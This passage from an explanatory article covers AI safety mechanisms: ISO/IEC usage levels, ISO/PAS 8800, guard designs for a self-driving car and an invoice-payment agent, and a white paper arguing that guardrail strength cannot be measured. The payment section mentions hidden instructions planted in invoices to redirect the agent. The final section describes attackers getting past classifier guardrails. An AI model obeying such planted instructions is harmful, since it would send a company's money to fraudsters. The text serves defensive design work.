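and the network may now cause a dangerous situation only once in about 210,000 hours. The requirement on the network is 21 times as strict, although the brake would perform just as well as before in a test without spray. Making the brake ten times as reliable in other conditions would hardly help, because the chance of failure would still be just over 2 percent. A guard therefore earns credit for the failures it stops when the AI component has already failed, and that depends heavily on its independence.

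ISO/IEC makes a similar point with a classification of AI by its role and technology. The roles, called usage levels, are:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system, making decisions or helping with tasks such as diagnosis |
| B | Used only to develop a safety-related system |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

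AI technology falls into one of three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, developers can fill the gaps in those standards with extra methods. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when it published the report in 2024, except at level D, where existing safety standards can still apply. ISO/IEC considers deep-learning models more likely to belong to Class II or III. Separating such a model from the safety function can therefore give designers an accepted way to use it when they would otherwise have none.

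Level C can be hard to tell from level D. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An emergency brake that fails once in 1,000 uses will allow more accidents if a worse network makes the car rely on it more often. A program that checks every payment against a fixed limit enforces that limit however many bad requests the agent makes, so the payment agent comes closer to level D than the car's network does.

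If a guard itself uses AI, ISO/IEC expects developers to consider how independent it is of the main model. For redundant models, ISO/IEC suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and types of AI. It also suggests using tests and simulations to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. Simulations are good at finding shared failures, but they can't rule out rare ones that nobody thought to simulate.

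### ISO/PAS 8800 and the standards in progress

Under ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification for cars, developers build an assurance argument for each project, a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's AI is safe enough. Engineers first use other standards to identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. They then derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose its architecture, prepare suitable data, and test and analyze the result. After the car goes on sale, they collect data from the road and periodically re-evaluate the argument.

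The specification covers both AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a neural network that monitors another network needs safety requirements of its own. ISO doesn't prescribe one set of detailed requirements for all projects, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Two carmakers could follow the specification and end up with different mechanisms, so it matters a great deal how critically someone examines their arguments.

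ISO published the specification in December 2024 and has listed it as due for revision since February 10, 2026. It abandoned an earlier plan to split the specification into two parts, and on October 7, 2026, it registered two projects for a full standard instead. Both have only just entered the committee's work programme (stage 20.00). *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. DIN, the German standards organization, began a related project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, on June 2, 2026.

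ISO/IEC TS 22440 is further along. It covers the same subject as TR 5469 but will add requirements, which a technical report doesn't contain. The first of its three parts contains the requirements, and the other two contain guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the uses that the specification covers: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed all three parts at stage 30.60, which means the voting or comment period on the committee drafts had closed. The period for the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on April 11.

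### Choosing mechanisms for the car

Suppose the car drives on city streets in daylight at up to 15 m/s. The main hazard is hitting someone, but unnecessary hard braking could also cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can define the safe actions as those that leave the car able to stop before the nearest obstacle. A laser can measure the distance to that obstacle without identifying it, so an emergency brake that uses the laser is the most important mechanism.

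The camera network should handle ordinary driving, with radar as a second channel, so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. If the laser also served as the second channel, a laser fault would disable both redundancy and supervision.

| Mechanism | Choice for the car | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Checks on time stamps, image quality, light and weather | Clear pictures that the network misreads |
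| Output monitor | Alarm when a tracked object vanishes | Objects the network never detected |
| Redundancy | Slow down if either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle | Objects both channels miss |
| Supervision | Emergency brake using the laser and the stopping distance | People who step out too close to the car, and roads more slippery than assumed |
| Reaction | Slow down, then stop in a suitable place, but stay put after a possible collision with a person | Blocked traffic, and faults that affect a whole fleet |

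The company leaves out an activation monitor for missed objects. In the experiments described earlier, such monitors either raised too many false alarms or still missed many objects. The company could use one to select pictures for retraining, but shouldn't rely on it to prevent collisions.

An important gap remains. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, a car travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road still needs 26.25 metres to stop. Better detection can't solve this, so the designer has to return to the choice of mechanism and add a speed limit beside parked vehicles. At 9 m/s, the car needs

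9 × 0.5 + 9² / (2 × 6) = 11.25 metres

and can just stop in time. The supervisor can enforce this limit because the laser detects the van before anyone steps out. The cost is a slower journey. Passing 300 metres of parked vehicles takes 33 seconds instead of 20.

### Choosing mechanisms for the payment agent

The payment agent's worst hazard is sending money to a fraudster because of a forged invoice, a hidden instruction or a misread account number. The designer can remove much of this hazard without a detector by having the agent supply only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, while the payment program takes the account number from the company's own records. A false account number on an invoice then has no effect, as long as the agent can't edit the records.

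| Mechanism | Choice for the agent | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | A scan of each invoice for instructions to the agent | A forged invoice that contains no instructions |
| Output monitor | A check that the total matches the lines of the invoice | Totals that are consistent but false |
| Redundancy | A second model that reads the amount from a picture of the page | Amounts that both models misread or that are false on the invoice |
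| Supervision | Approved suppliers, payment caps and a block on repeated invoice numbers | Small payments to the wrong approved supplier |
| Reaction | A hold on doubtful payments until a clerk has checked them | Errors the clerk doesn't notice |

The second model needs the most careful justification because its false alarms take up staff time. Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a day and disagreement between the two models raises a false alarm on 2 percent of them. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each of these eight invoices loses 80 minutes a day. The company might therefore use the second model only for larger invoices and accept an occasional misreading of a small one.

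Delay matters less here than in the car. Most invoices aren't due for days, so the company can hold payments for an hour, as suggested earlier.

With these mechanisms, wrong payments made without a clerk's approval total at most $20,000 a day and go to known suppliers, so the company has a good chance of recovering the money. The most serious remaining risk is a fraudster who persuades a clerk to change a supplier's account number. Another model wouldn't help much. The clerk should confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number the company already had, and a second clerk could approve it.

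### Can anyone measure the strength of a guardrail?

The calculation for the car depended on how often the emergency brake fails. A white paper from the University of York argues that nobody can measure the strength of the guardrails around very large models. "Guardrails" usually means the classifiers and other checks that block harmful requests, answers or actions. If the paper is right, a developer can't count on such a guardrail in a risk calculation the way an engineer counts on a tested brake.

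The objection challenges the developer's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A general chatbot has an almost unlimited range of uses, and its attackers look for the cases that testers missed.

A guardrail that blocks all 3,000 attacks in a test may still fail often in use. If future attacks were a random sample from the same source, the developer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would succeed. But attackers keep trying until something works, then repeat it, and an attack that works may succeed nearly every time. Adding layers doesn't solve the problem, because the same attack may get past several of them.

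One reply from developers who rely on layers is to measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how likely it is to succeed. If skilled testers need hundreds of hours to get past a guardrail, it will stop many less skilled or less patient attackers. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and a new tool could suddenly reduce the effort needed.

A guardrail can be worth adding even if its failure rate is unknown. If tests show that a system resists more attacks with a classifier than without one, that is a good reason to add the classifier, but it doesn't show that the system is safe enough to release. A company that would have withheld the model without guardrails needs stronger evidence before releasing it with them.

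Developers can also monitor the system after release, find successful attacks and repair the guardrail. This works when each attack does limited harm and leaves a trace, but it is a poor defence against a single answer that helps someone build a weapon.

The best reply to the York objection is to limit what the model can do, as the payment agent's daily limit does, so that safety depends less on the guardrail. The company still has to verify the program that enforces the limit, but that program is small and its task is precise. A general chatbot that might reveal dangerous knowledge can't be limited in a comparable way except by removing the knowledge or restricting who can use the model. The objection is therefore strongest for open-ended systems where one failure could be catastrophic, and much weaker for systems with narrow permissions.
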